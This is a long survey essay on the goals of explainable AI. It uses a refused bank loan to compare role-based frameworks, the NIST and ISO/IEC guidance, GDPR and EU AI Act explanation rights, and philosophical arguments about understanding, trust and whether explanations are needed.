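Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema studied how neural networks work out sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) when reading from left to right. A network could finish each bracket before using its result, and would then hold 2 − 3 = −1 after reading the 3. Or it could keep a running total, flipping signs as needed, and would hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 at the same point. The researchers trained a second network to read these values from the first one's internal activity, and the running total fitted better. This method can distinguish only between strategies that researchers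 have already thought of.

Zednik matches questions to roles by analysing what each role involves, not by studying clerks or auditors at work. He isn't entirely consistent, since he gives examiners why-questions in the main argument and how-questions in the conclusion. An auditor could well need both, because even if the bank removed birthplace from its data, the network might reconstruct it from other features, and examining the network's internal categories might reveal this.

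### Sorting by expertise

Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, reviewed 226 papers and sorted eight design goals by users' knowledge of machine learning. AI novices use AI products in daily life, and their goals are algorithmic transparency, user trust and reliance, bias mitigation and privacy awareness. Data experts, who include data scientists and specialists such as doctors, want to inspect models visually and to tune them or choose between them. AI experts design the algorithms, and their goals are model interpretability and debugging.

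Mohseni and colleagues group the goals this way mainly for convenience and accept that they overlap. For example, an engineer and a member of the public may both want to reduce bias but need different tools. The framework is useful in practice because it pairs goals with ways of measuring them. Researchers can test whether novices understand a model by asking them to predict its output, and can use computational measures to check the accuracy of a method meant for engineers.

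Expertise is a better guide to what people can follow than to what they want. If a bank refuses a loan to a machine-learning engineer, the engineer can follow a more technical explanation than most applicants but still wants the loan. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticizes role-based frameworks for confusing people's expertise with their goals. These frameworks tend to give detailed debugging tools to creators, who are usually the experts, although an auditor with less technical knowledge might also want to examine individual cases and features closely.

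### The loan refusal in four frameworks

The table shows where each framework puts four people connected with the refused loan.

| Person | Langer and colleagues | Tomsett and colleagues | Zednik | Mohseni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Affected party: fairness, morality, informed consent | Decision-subject: understanding, challenging or changing the decision | Why-questions | AI novice: mainly bias mitigation and privacy awareness |
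| Loan officer | User: usability, calibrated trust | Operator or executor: passing on useful information, or deciding well | What-questions for an operator, why-questions for an executor | Data expert: inspecting, tuning and choosing models |
| Developer | Developer: verification, performance | Creator: improving the system | How-questions, sometimes where-questions | AI expert: interpretability, debugging |
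| Regulator | Regulator: accountability, trustworthiness | Examiner: auditing the system and its past decisions | Mainly why-questions | No separate group |

The frameworks agree most about the developer, perhaps because many XAI researchers develop models themselves. They serve the applicant less well. The applicant might learn from an answer to Zednik's why-question that the system associates low income with default, but not that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. If the bank recorded the income wrongly, the applicant also needs to see the figure the system used. That figure is part of the answer to a what-question, which Zednik thinks decision-subjects have little reason to ask.

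The loan officer's role depends on who makes the decisions at the bank. In Tomsett and colleagues' example, customer-facing staff pass on decisions that follow rules set by senior employees, so the staff are operators and the senior employees are executors. An officer in that position mostly needs explanations to answer applicants' questions, while one who can overrule the model needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. The goals that Mohseni and colleagues give data experts don't suit either officer very well, because neither officer's job is to tune the model.

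The regulator and the applicant may both ask for fairness but need different explanations. Langer and colleagues suggest that an affected person will focus on their own treatment and need an explanation of one decision, while a regulator will look for general patterns and need an explanation of the whole model. They add that a regulator may never use the system directly and may rely on a developer to extract and explain the information. This could save the regulator a lot of technical work, but if the developer works for the bank, the regulator would depend on the organization it is supposed to check.

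### Several roles and conflicting wants

One person can have several of the roles in the table. Someone who plans a car journey on a phone is the operator, the executor and the decision-subject. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who the executor is when a doctor uses a system to recommend treatment. The doctor chooses which options to offer and would be responsible for a mistake, but the patient makes the final decision.

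A person's questions also change with the task. When repairing the network, the bank's developer wants to know how it works, but might ask a regulator's questions when preparing for an audit. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* objects that frameworks present roles as fairly static even when they allow people to have more than one. The philosopher Florian Boge goes further and argues that the aims of explanation vary with the context more than with the person.

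Research on working practice gives some support to this objection. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, studied how industry practitioners deal with interpretability and identified three roles: model builders, breakers and consumers. They found that people's tasks changed as a project moved from planning to building to deployment, and that people negotiated interpretability with one another. A bank can use a list of what each role wants to decide whom to consult, but it still has to ask those people what they need.

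Even a complete list would contain conflicting goals. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an applicant may want to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender worries that applicants will game the system. The severity of this conflict depends on what the explanation encourages applicants to do. An applicant who raises their income to £45,000 will probably find it easier to repay, so the bank loses little by telling them. The bank has more to lose if applicants learn tricks like the one with credit limits in Lipton's example. It would do better to stop relying on a feature that applicants can manipulate so easily than to keep the rule secret.

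Explanations can also serve one party's goals while working against another's. In an earlier experiment, Langer and co-authors gave participants extra information about an automated system for selecting job candidates. Participants found the process more transparent but accepted it less. A regulator that requires transparency would count this as progress, while a company that wants people to accept its system would not. The company's own goals may conflict, because it also wants to comply with the regulator. The drop in acceptance isn't necessarily a bad result, since the information may have given participants good reason to object.

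People who want an explanation aren't always entitled to one. In Tomsett and colleagues' military example, a system helps an armed force find a person it intends to capture or kill. That person is a decision-subject and would like to know how to avoid detection, but nobody would expect the army to explain. Langer and colleagues give the milder example of a candidate who asks why they scored badly on a recruitment test. A full answer might help later candidates game the test and make it useless.

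Langer and colleagues propose judging such wants by whether they are compatible with established moral theories and whether any law demands or forbids them. This is sensible, but they don't explain what to do when moral theories disagree or no law applies. Zednik argues that applicants may reasonably ask which facts about them counted, but not how the system processes those facts, because their data belongs to them and the system belongs to its provider. Ownership may justify keeping the code secret, but it is a weak reason for withholding information that an applicant needs to correct a mistake.

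These roles can make competing demands, and Tomsett and colleagues note that a system's creator-owners ultimately choose how much of it to explain to each role. They suggest that owners use the framework to identify conflicts and plan how to manage them. If the bank owns the network, it would decide how much to tell the applicant, even though a good explanation might help the applicant overturn the bank's decision.

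## Goals set by standards and law

If the law entitles a refused loan applicant to an explanation, the bank can't decide alone how much to tell them, even if it owns the network. Legislators have to decide who may ask for an explanation and what that person should be able to do with it, questions that researchers can leave open. Companies can also choose to follow guidance on explanations published by standards bodies.

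### NIST's four principles

NIST, the US agency for measurement standards, released draft principles for XAI in 2020 and published the final version in September 2021. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define them as follows:

- Explanation: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand the explanations.
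- Explanation accuracy: an explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, the system's process or both.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Only "meaningful" is a goal in the sense of an effect on people, because a system meets it when the recipient understands the explanation. Explanation accuracy is a quality of the explanation, roughly what other authors call fidelity. The explanation principle is a precondition for both. A system can satisfy it with reasons that are wrong or unintelligible, or without giving reasons for any particular decision, since "process" includes the system's design and the data behind it. For example, the bank could publish a report on how it built the network without telling the applicant anything about the refusal.

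The knowledge limits principle describes a quality of the system, although Phillips and colleagues present it as a property of explanations. Their example is a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple and replies that it can't find a bird. Similarly, a network trained only on homeowners' applications should not score a renter. If it passed the renter's file to a loan officer instead, it would stay within its limits without explaining anything.

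The principles don't specify what people should do with their understanding, which Phillips and colleagues call the explanation's purpose. Their examples include a developer who wants to debug a model and a regulator who wants to check compliance. The purpose affects how much detail is appropriate. The US weather service's alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" leaves out why forecasters issued the warning, so it might score badly on accuracy, but people need to take shelter quickly. A developer looking for a fault may need a long technical account.

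This flexibility makes the principles widely applicable, but it also leaves open how much accuracy the bank should give up for clarity. The principles also don't establish whether the bank owes the applicant an explanation at all. Phillips and colleagues accept that some AI systems may not need explanations, and they propose the principles only for systems that are "intended or required to be explainable".

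### The ISO/IEC specification

The standards organizations ISO and IEC come closer to listing goals in TS 6254, which covers "objectives and approaches" for explainability (ISO/IEC, 2025). They published it in September 2025 as a technical specification, a type of document for subjects that aren't yet ready for a full International Standard. It offers guidance and has no legal force of its own.

ISO/IEC defines explainability as the property of an AI system that lets a given audience understand the reasons for its behaviour, and doesn't distinguish explainability from interpretability. The reasons can be a rationale, which is the information the system based its decision on, or a justification, which is information that would have been sufficient to reach that decision, whether or not it influenced the system. An explanation expresses either one in a form people can understand.

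By this definition, the bank's letter explains the refusal if it cites the applicant's high debts, even if the network relied on their postcode. The same letter would fail NIST's principle of explanation accuracy. The ISO/IEC definition has the advantage of covering systems that argue for a recommendation, where a doctor may care more about whether the argument is sound than about how the system reached the recommendation. But it would also let a bank call a misleading letter an explanation.

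ISO/IEC's overarching goal for explainability is to evaluate the trustworthiness of AI systems. This is more careful than the 2019 survey's claim that every explainable model should be trustworthy, because an evaluation can find that a system is untrustworthy. The specification's wording is less careful where it lists "strengthening the confidence in the system" among the concrete objectives, since an accurate explanation of a discriminatory network ought to weaken people's confidence in it.

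Other objectives depend on the audience. Developers want to find and fix faults, while users want to decide how far to rely on a system. Service providers may need to show that they comply with the law. Policy makers want to know what explanation methods can and can't do, so that they can write workable rules. The specification has headings for ten audiences, and ISO/IEC acknowledges that they overlap and don't cover everyone.

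One person can also have several objectives. In an ISO/IEC example, a judge first decides whether to use an automated bail assessment at all, and later wants to know how reliable its score is for a particular defendant. The judge needs evidence about the whole system for the first question and about the individual case for the second.

The specification classes a loan applicant as an "end user", although it has a separate category for "AI subjects". ISO/IEC recommends that explanations for end users emphasize factors they can understand and control, and allows comprehension to take priority over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. The bank's letter would therefore concentrate on income and debts. That would help an applicant who wants to reapply, but it would give less attention to age and birthplace, which applicants can't change and which are the factors most likely to give them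 grounds for a complaint.

### The right to information about automated decisions

People can enforce a legal right against a bank, but not a voluntary standard. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

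In some circumstances, Article 22 of the GDPR permits fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, for instance when they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

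Lawyers disputed for years whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), confirmed that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and disclosed a score that suggested very good credit standing. But according to the Austrian court handling the case, the actual profile had classed her as not creditworthy.

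The Austrian court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose the formula and the value it had assigned to CK for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule over the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the company's answer.

The CJEU took a different view of what counts as meaningful. The company must describe, in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used, however complex the system is. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU also suggested that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is very close to the counterfactual that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed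 in 2017.

Because of the words "actually applied", a justification in the ISO/IEC sense wouldn't satisfy the CJEU if it gave the applicant with the suspicious postcode reasons the network never used. The applicant could still find it hard to tell a true account from a false one. If a company objects that the necessary information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see and might be able to check the explanation. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

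The right applies only to automated decisions, a limit that matters for many loans. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier case, about the credit agency SCHUFA, in which the CJEU held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. So a lender can't escape the rules just by having an employee sign refusals that follow an agency's score. But if the bank's loan officer genuinely reconsiders each application, the refusal may fall outside Article 22, and the applicant may lose the right to this kind of explanation.

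### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers, such as banks, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This goal resembles calibrated trust, since a loan officer should know what a risk score means and when not to follow it.

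Article 13 would benefit the applicant only indirectly, through better decisions. If the bank developed the network itself, it would be both provider and deployer, so the information would pass from one department to another.

Article 86 gives the applicant the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers people significantly affected by a decision that a deployer based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, if they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right would cover a refusal by a loan officer who had relied on the network. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

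An explanation under Article 86 might therefore state that the network rated the applicant high-risk, that the officer agreed, and that low income was the main reason. This could show how much the officer deferred to the network, which a counterfactual about income would not show. But the article doesn't expressly require the bank to state what income would have been enough.

### What applies in December 2026

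The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed many of them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Article 13 is among the postponed provisions. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as safety components. Even after Article 13 applies to credit scoring, the bank may not have to change a network that was already in service, because the amended Act has a grace period for systems on the market or in use before a cut-off date. The grace period lasts until someone significantly changes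 the system's design.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It appears to have kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026, because it belongs to a different chapter from the postponed duties. But it refers to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed until December 2027. A bank could therefore argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then, though an applicant could reply that legislators would have said so if they had wanted to delay the right. For now, an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

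The standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems, on quality management. A provider that follows such a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Following TS 6254 doesn't create that presumption.

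The table applies each text to the refused loan.

| Text | What the explanation should achieve | What the applicant would receive | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST principles | The recipient understands | An accurate and understandable explanation of the refusal or of the system's process | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | The audience can evaluate the system's trustworthiness and pursue its own objectives | Reasons the applicant can understand and act on, which may not be the network's own | Voluntary |
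| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer interprets the output and uses it appropriately | Nothing directly | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An affected person understands the decision and the system's part in it | The network's role and the main elements of the refusal | Apparently applies, but its practical effect is uncertain |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person can give their view and contest the decision | The data used and the principles actually applied, perhaps as a counterfactual | Applies to automated decisions |

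If the bank recorded the wrong income, the most useful provision may be the right of access to personal data, which doesn't involve explanation. The CJEU points out that the opening words of Article 15(1) already give people this right so that they can check their data. A copy of the file would show the applicant the incorrect £30,000, and the GDPR gives them a right to have it corrected.

### Explaining so that people can contest

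The CJEU holds that the main purpose of the right to information about an automated decision is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision effectively. The rights to do so would not fully protect people who couldn't understand the reasons for the decision. According to the subtitle of *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge" the decision.

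Still, the law arguably protects understanding for more than its use in a dispute. Article 15 doesn't require people to show that a decision harmed them or that they plan to challenge it, so an applicant whom the network approved could ask for the same information. The wider right of access also helps people check that a company is using their data lawfully, or seek erasure or compensation. Someone who reads the bank's explanation and concludes that the refusal was correct has also gained something, despite having nothing to contest. Article 86 is more like a remedy, because only people who believe a decision has harmed them can use it.

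Contesting a decision therefore seems to be the main goal of the GDPR right, but not the only one. The duty gives the bank a separate goal, compliance, which Samek and colleagues included in their list of purposes. The bank can comply without caring whether the applicant challenges the decision, and it might prefer no challenge.

An explanation could meet the CJEU's conditions without helping a person contest the decision, because the conditions mostly concern the explanation's qualities. It must be relevant, concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The Austrian court had asked whether the information must allow a challenge in a "real, profound and promising way", but the CJEU didn't adopt that wording. The CJEU also had no evidence on whether people who receive concise explanations contest decisions more successfully than people who receive none.

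An explanation also has to make claims that could prove false, as Lipton observed, or there is nothing to dispute. Dun & Bradstreet disclosed a score to CK that was specific enough for the Austrian court to see that the score didn't fit the actual profile. If the company had written only that it had considered "a range of personal factors", its answer would have been shorter and easier to understand, but CK would have had much less to challenge.

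## Explanations as means to other ends

The CJEU treats an explanation mainly as a means of contesting a decision. XAI researchers also treat explanations as means to an end, most often trust, but they seldom work out how an explanation leads to that end. Philosophers who have tried to work this out disagree about which goals need explanations at all.

### From explainability to trust

A team of computer scientists and philosophers found the same reasoning in many XAI papers, though most authors leave it unstated. A model lacks a capability such as explainability, an XAI method supplies it, and people then trust the model. For the bank, the full argument would run:

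1. The loan officer can explain the network's predictions if and only if the network is explainable to the officer.
2. The goal of the explanation is to create trust among the people the decisions affect, such as the applicant.
3. The officer can create this trust if and only if the applicant accepts the explanation as a justification for the decision.
4. If the applicant accepts it as a justification, the explanation creates trust.

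The argument reads equally well with "interpretable" or "transparent" in place of "explainable", so it doesn't depend on what exactly the method supplies.

Explainability isn't enough for trust. A loan officer may perfectly understand the network that assessed an application and still fail to convince the applicant that the refusal was justified. If the explanation shows that the applicant's postcode counted against them, the applicant shouldn't be convinced.

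Accepting an explanation isn't necessary for trust either. People also trust a system because it has worked well in the past, or because they trust whoever recommends it. Step 3 excludes these cases by allowing trust only where the applicant accepts an explanation.

Calibrated trust is harder to get from reputation alone. If a model has been right 90% of the time, the loan officer can expect one mistake in ten but doesn't know which decisions will be wrong. An explanation might help the officer spot the mistake, but so might an estimate of the model's certainty in each case. Experiments on whether explanations improve trust have had mixed results.

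Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives another reason to doubt a simple link between understanding a model and trusting it. Trusting a model means deciding to accept its output and act on it, which depends on a person's goals, resources and willingness to take risks. Two loan officers could understand the same explanation equally well and reasonably make different decisions if one works for a bank that can't afford many defaults.

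### Seven questions about a spam filter

The paper that reconstructed this argument proposes starting more modestly, by asking which questions XAI methods can answer. In its thought experiment, a user called Alice notices that her email program has classified a message as spam. She might ask seven questions, and the paper concludes that current methods address only one.

| Alice's question | The team's verdict |
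|---|---|
| Why did the filter class this message as spam? | The answer lies in how developers chose the data and trained the filter, which XAI methods don't examine |
| How does the filter distinguish spam from other email? | XAI methods address this |
| What distinguishes the two in the training data? | Ordinary machine learning can find simple rules; XAI helps only by answering the question above |
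| How does the filter work? | The answer is a description of the whole training procedure |
| Does it work like Alice's old filter? | Almost certainly not, if both are complex |
| Why does it disagree with Alice? | It almost certainly reasons differently, and Alice may be unable to state her own reasoning |
| What is spam, as opposed to normal email? | This depends on whether people agree on a definition |

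Writing out the filter's whole formula would answer the remaining question correctly but wouldn't help Alice. The formula might be too long, or might use "technical attributes", such as numbers that a program computes from the text and that have no meaning for her. She needs a short description in "interpreted attributes", such as the sender's domain or the presence of the word "money". The team therefore takes the core question of XAI to be how someone can represent a model as a simple function of interpreted attributes. In symbols, the task is to find $g$ and $t$ such that

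$$f(x)\approx g(t(x))$$

Here $f$ is the filter, $t$ translates an email $x$ into attributes that Alice understands, and $g$ is a simple rule that uses those attributes. LIME and many other methods address the approximation problem of finding $g$, but researchers have done less work on the translation problem of finding $t$.

Translation can be trivial, difficult or impossible. If the filter receives only a 1 or a 0, depending on whether the email contains "money", Alice needs one sentence of explanation. If it relies on a computed number that happens to rise when "money" appears, somebody has to discover the connection. If the number matches no human concept, it can't be translated. Translation also depends on the user, because an IP address means something to a system administrator but perhaps nothing to Alice.

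The team dismisses Alice's question about her own message too quickly. Suppose a counterfactual method finds that the filter would have let the message through without the words "free prize". Most people would accept that as an answer to why the filter blocked it, and it requires no knowledge of the filter's training. The team places counterfactuals under the core question by calling them local approximations, but a counterfactual states exactly what one change would do, without using a simpler model.

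The core question still describes what most methods deliver more realistically than promises of trust or fairness do. A perfect answer would show Alice how the filter sorts her email, but she would have to decide whether to rely on it. The team does not settle which goals XAI ought to serve.

### Choosing a method to fit an end

Buchholz connects methods to goals with a principle from means-end epistemology, which judges ways of forming beliefs by whether they serve a person's aims. Given an end, someone ought to adopt certain means if and only if those means further it. In XAI, the end includes the topic $t$ that needs explaining, the audience $s$ and the goal $g$. The suitable methods form a set:

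$$M(t,s,g)=\{m: m\text{ explains }t\text{ to }s\text{ in a way that furthers }g\}$$

Making the end more precise shrinks the set of suitable explanation methods, but usually leaves several, and one method can serve several ends. To choose a method, a bank should start from the goal, work out what someone would need to understand to reach it, and then look for a way to produce that understanding.

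The table applies this to the refused loan. The judgments about counterfactuals for the applicant follow Buchholz, and the others are based on what each method produces.

| End | LIME | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| A loan officer judges whether to rely on one prediction | Suitable if the approximation is close | Limited, because it shows the effect of one change |
| The applicant contests the refusal | Limited, because it gives weights but no threshold | Suitable |
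| The applicant wants approval next year | Unsuitable, because it doesn't show how much must change | Unsuitable, because it ignores cause and effect |
| A regulator looks for discrimination across all decisions | Unsuitable alone, because it covers one case at a time | Unsuitable alone, for the same reason |

Buchholz concludes that nobody should use counterfactuals to advise people on reversing a decision. This is a good default, but it has exceptions. For example, the counterfactual would be sound advice if the applicant could pay off a small debt without affecting anything else the network considers, and the bank kept using the same network.

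The account explains why researchers can disagree about methods without either side being wrong. Buchholz compares two systems that give explanations in ordinary sentences. One, by Hendricks and co-authors, explains that a bird is a Western Grebe because it has "a long white neck, pointy yellow beak and red eye". The other, by Kim and co-authors, explains that a self-driving car is moving forward because no other cars are in its lane. The bird system looks for visible features that fit the classification and set the species apart from similar ones. The car system builds its sentence from the parts of the scene the controller attended to. An engineer investigating a crash would therefore want the second kind of explanation, even if the first kind read better.

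Not every dispute comes from different ends, however. Rudin and the defenders of post-hoc explanation may both want judges to make fair bail decisions but disagree about whether an imperfect explanation helps. Stating the end more clearly won't settle that disagreement, because it is about whether the means works. Buchholz's account also covers only opaque models, so it leaves out the means Rudin prefers, a transparent model. A bank that wants its officers to understand refusals should compare LIME with a transparent points table as well as with other post-hoc methods.

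In 2022, Buchholz complained that the GDPR and the draft AI Act required transparency without stating precisely what people should come to understand. The CJEU has since partly answered this for automated decisions. It named the data and principles actually applied as the topic of the explanation, and contesting the decision as a goal.

### Proximate and ultimate aims

In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge distinguishes the proximate aim of XAI, which is for someone to understand part of a model, from its ultimate aim, which is whatever that understanding is for. He adapts the distinction from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who applied it to causes. When a warbler flies south on 25 August, the proximate cause is the arrival of a cold wind. The ultimate causes are the lack of food in winter and the bird's genetic disposition to migrate.

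In one of Boge's examples, attendees at a conference were asked to imagine needing surgery for cancer. They could choose a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death or a robot with a 2% risk, but nobody understood how the robot worked. All but one chose the human. Among real patients, that choice would have meant about 13 more deaths per 100 operations. Explaining the robot would serve the proximate aim of making it understandable. The ultimate aim, Boge argues, would be for patients to consent to the most reliable treatment, or simply to save lives.

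The example shows that the ultimate aim can have nothing to do with explanation. Judging explanations by that aim alone is risky, because a comforting but false account of the robot might persuade as many patients as a true one. Consent based on a false account isn't informed, so the explanation has to be faithful even if a false one would save as many lives. The hospital could also try to persuade patients in other ways, such as publishing its trial results or having a surgeon supervise the robot.

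Boge takes a second case from Baum and co-authors. A company's automated hiring system ranks an applicant called April last, perhaps because she is a Black woman, and the company rejects her. If no human understood the ranking, it would be hard to hold anyone responsible. But a human resources employee who had an explanation showing the role of April's race and sex, and let the rejection stand, could be responsible for it. The proximate aim of the explanation is to reveal the reasons for the ranking, and the ultimate aim is to establish who is accountable.

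Boge concludes from these cases that ultimate aims vary more with the context of use than with the individual. This is plausible for the surgery, where the patient and the hospital both want the patient to survive. It is less convincing for the hiring case, where a court may want to establish responsibility, April probably wants a fair chance at the job, and the company may want to hire well and avoid being sued. The context limits which aims make sense, but people with different interests can still disagree about them.

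Boge also criticizes Buchholz for describing mostly proximate aims. This criticism is fair to the part of Buchholz's account that covers only topic and audience, but the extended version allows a further goal, and even a chain of goals in which each is a means to the next. The two accounts are therefore compatible, with Boge's ultimate aim at the end of the chain.

In science, Boge argues, the ultimate aim is to understand the phenomena, such as how proteins fold, and not the model that predicts them. Scientists could get there in three ways:

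- They could explain the model, discover how it makes its predictions and adopt its approach themselves.
- They could use XAI to find out which variables the model relies on, then build a separate theoretical model that matches its predictions and also explains them. Physicists have started to develop methods for this.
- They could study the model's predictions directly, without XAI, though this would probably give them a weaker understanding.

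Go players who learned from AlphaGo's moves without knowing why it made them were doing something like the third. For scientists, a faithful explanation of a model is useful only if it leads to knowledge about the world, and there is no guarantee that it will. A model may predict correctly for reasons that don't reflect how the phenomenon works, as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data showed.

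### Reaching the end without an explanation

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people can often use algorithms responsibly without interpreting them. In Krishnan's view, "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can establish whether a technical feature provides it. People often want interpretability only as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. In those cases, insisting on it mistakes one possible solution for the problem and discourages people from looking for others. Krishnan holds that such terms conceal people's real goals, and Buchholz counts safety among those goals.

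The argument is strongest where people can measure the goal itself. A bank with suitable records can estimate whether its network satisfies equal opportunity, and a hospital can test a system's safety in a trial. Medicine has long accepted evidence of this kind. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses a similar argument by Alex John London, who notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Lithium has stabilized patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

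Buijsman replies that a diagnostic model is more like the doctor who prescribes a drug than like the drug itself. The doctor may not know how lithium works but can say why they chose it, for example because it helped similar patients in trials. Other doctors can then check the choice. They can't do this when a model recommends lithium without giving reasons. This answers the analogy with drugs well, but it leaves open whether checking reasons is better than checking results, as Buijsman partly concedes.

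Páez, though not replying to Krishnan, gives a reason to think that past results aren't enough. Conditions may change after training so that patterns in the old data no longer hold, which researchers call dataset shift. A bank could watch for this by monitoring defaults, but defaults take time to appear. The FICO data, for example, records whether borrowers fell behind within two years. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If an explanation showed that the network relied heavily on something likely to change, such as local house prices, the bank could act before it lost money. Boge cites other philosophers who argue that to estimate how reliable a model is, people sometimes need to know what principles it follows.

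Another reply is that some goals include giving reasons. Someone can't contest a decision effectively without knowing what it rested on, and Páez argues that people can't assign blame for an unexpected harmful decision if they know only the model's past accuracy. In such cases an explanation is part of what people want, and measuring outcomes can't replace it. Krishnan's own example of justification may be one of these cases. A bank could justify using its network by citing the network's record, but it would still owe the applicant a justification for the refusal.

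Another objection, from Robbins, is that people can judge whether a model's reasons are good only if they already know which considerations are acceptable, and then they could program those considerations directly instead of using machine learning. Buijsman answers that people can often recognize a good decision without being able to write down the rules for making one. Passengers, for example, can tell whether someone drives well but would struggle to specify how to drive. Similarly, the loan officer may see that a postcode is a bad reason for refusing a loan without being able to write a complete lending policy.

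So Krishnan is right that a bank shouldn't assume it needs explanations, but it will need them for some goals. Grote takes a similarly practical view of medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treating opacity as a problem insofar as it may stop a model from working in new settings or lead doctors and machines to make worse decisions together. He then compares XAI with two alternatives: trusting a model's proven reliability and building interpretable models from the start.

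### Understanding as the common aim

Páez thinks the field is united by one aim, understanding. Terms such as explainability and trustworthiness are underspecified, and researchers can't tell whether an explanation succeeds until they know what it means to understand a model or a decision.

He separates understanding from explanation because philosophers traditionally require explanations to be true. In his view, nobody can give a true and complete account of why a deep network made a particular decision, but people can understand things through representations that aren't strictly true. A subway map distorts the distances between stations, which makes it easier to use, but it must still show the right lines and connections. A simplified model of the bank's network could be "true enough" in the same way, provided it matches the network where that matters, makes its limits clear and suits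 its reader.

Páez wants people to have some grasp of how a system's parts depend on one another, which they need to answer questions about unfamiliar cases. A record of which inputs lead to which outputs is not enough. He compares having only such a record to knowing that greenhouse gases cause global warming without being able to predict the effect of a huge volcanic eruption. By his standard, changing an applicant's income and watching the result gives only a shallow, "functional" understanding of the network.

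Some goals, however, don't require deeper understanding, such as contesting a refusal based on the wrong income. The line between shallow and deep understanding is also hard to draw. Páez recommends simplified models as the best route to deeper understanding. LIME explains a decision by building a simplified model around it, yet Páez classes LIME as functional.

Langer and colleagues similarly treat understanding as the link between an explanation and every desideratum. But an aim that covers the whole field doesn't help much in choosing between methods or classifying papers, as the 2019 survey's huge informativeness category showed. In Páez's own example, a subway map is good for changing trains and bad for estimating a walk, so how much understanding is enough, and of what, depends on the further aim. He accepts this for film recommendations, where most users have no reason to study the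 algorithm. Understanding is therefore better described as the proximate aim that XAI methods share than as a substitute for their ultimate aims.

### The call to move beyond XAI

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by nearly 50 researchers, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers in explainable AI pursue "incompatible goals" that are too different for one field. Some projects seek users' trust, others help developers debug models, and others try to satisfy regulators who want accountability.

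These goals differ but are not inherently incompatible. An explanation that exposes a network's use of postcodes could help a developer repair the network and a regulator judge it. Conflicts do arise, for instance when a company wants customers to accept its system and a customer wants to know when to reject it, but they come from people's interests and would remain if the goals had different names. The shared name does more harm when people use evidence for one goal to support claims about another. Afroogh and colleagues make a fair point that XAI methods have mostly benefited developers, although DARPA meant them for end users.

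Afroogh and colleagues criticize the field for having many goals, but they test it against one, users' trust, which they adopt as the primary goal. They consider only post-hoc explanations of complex models and treat debugging as a secondary benefit. Much of their evidence therefore concerns whether post-hoc explanations improve trust, and doesn't show that XAI fails at its other goals. Their focus on trust also affects their claim that nobody would need explanations from a system that was always accurate. That may be true for a user deciding whether to rely on the system, but a scientist who wanted to know why its predictions were correct would still need an explanation.

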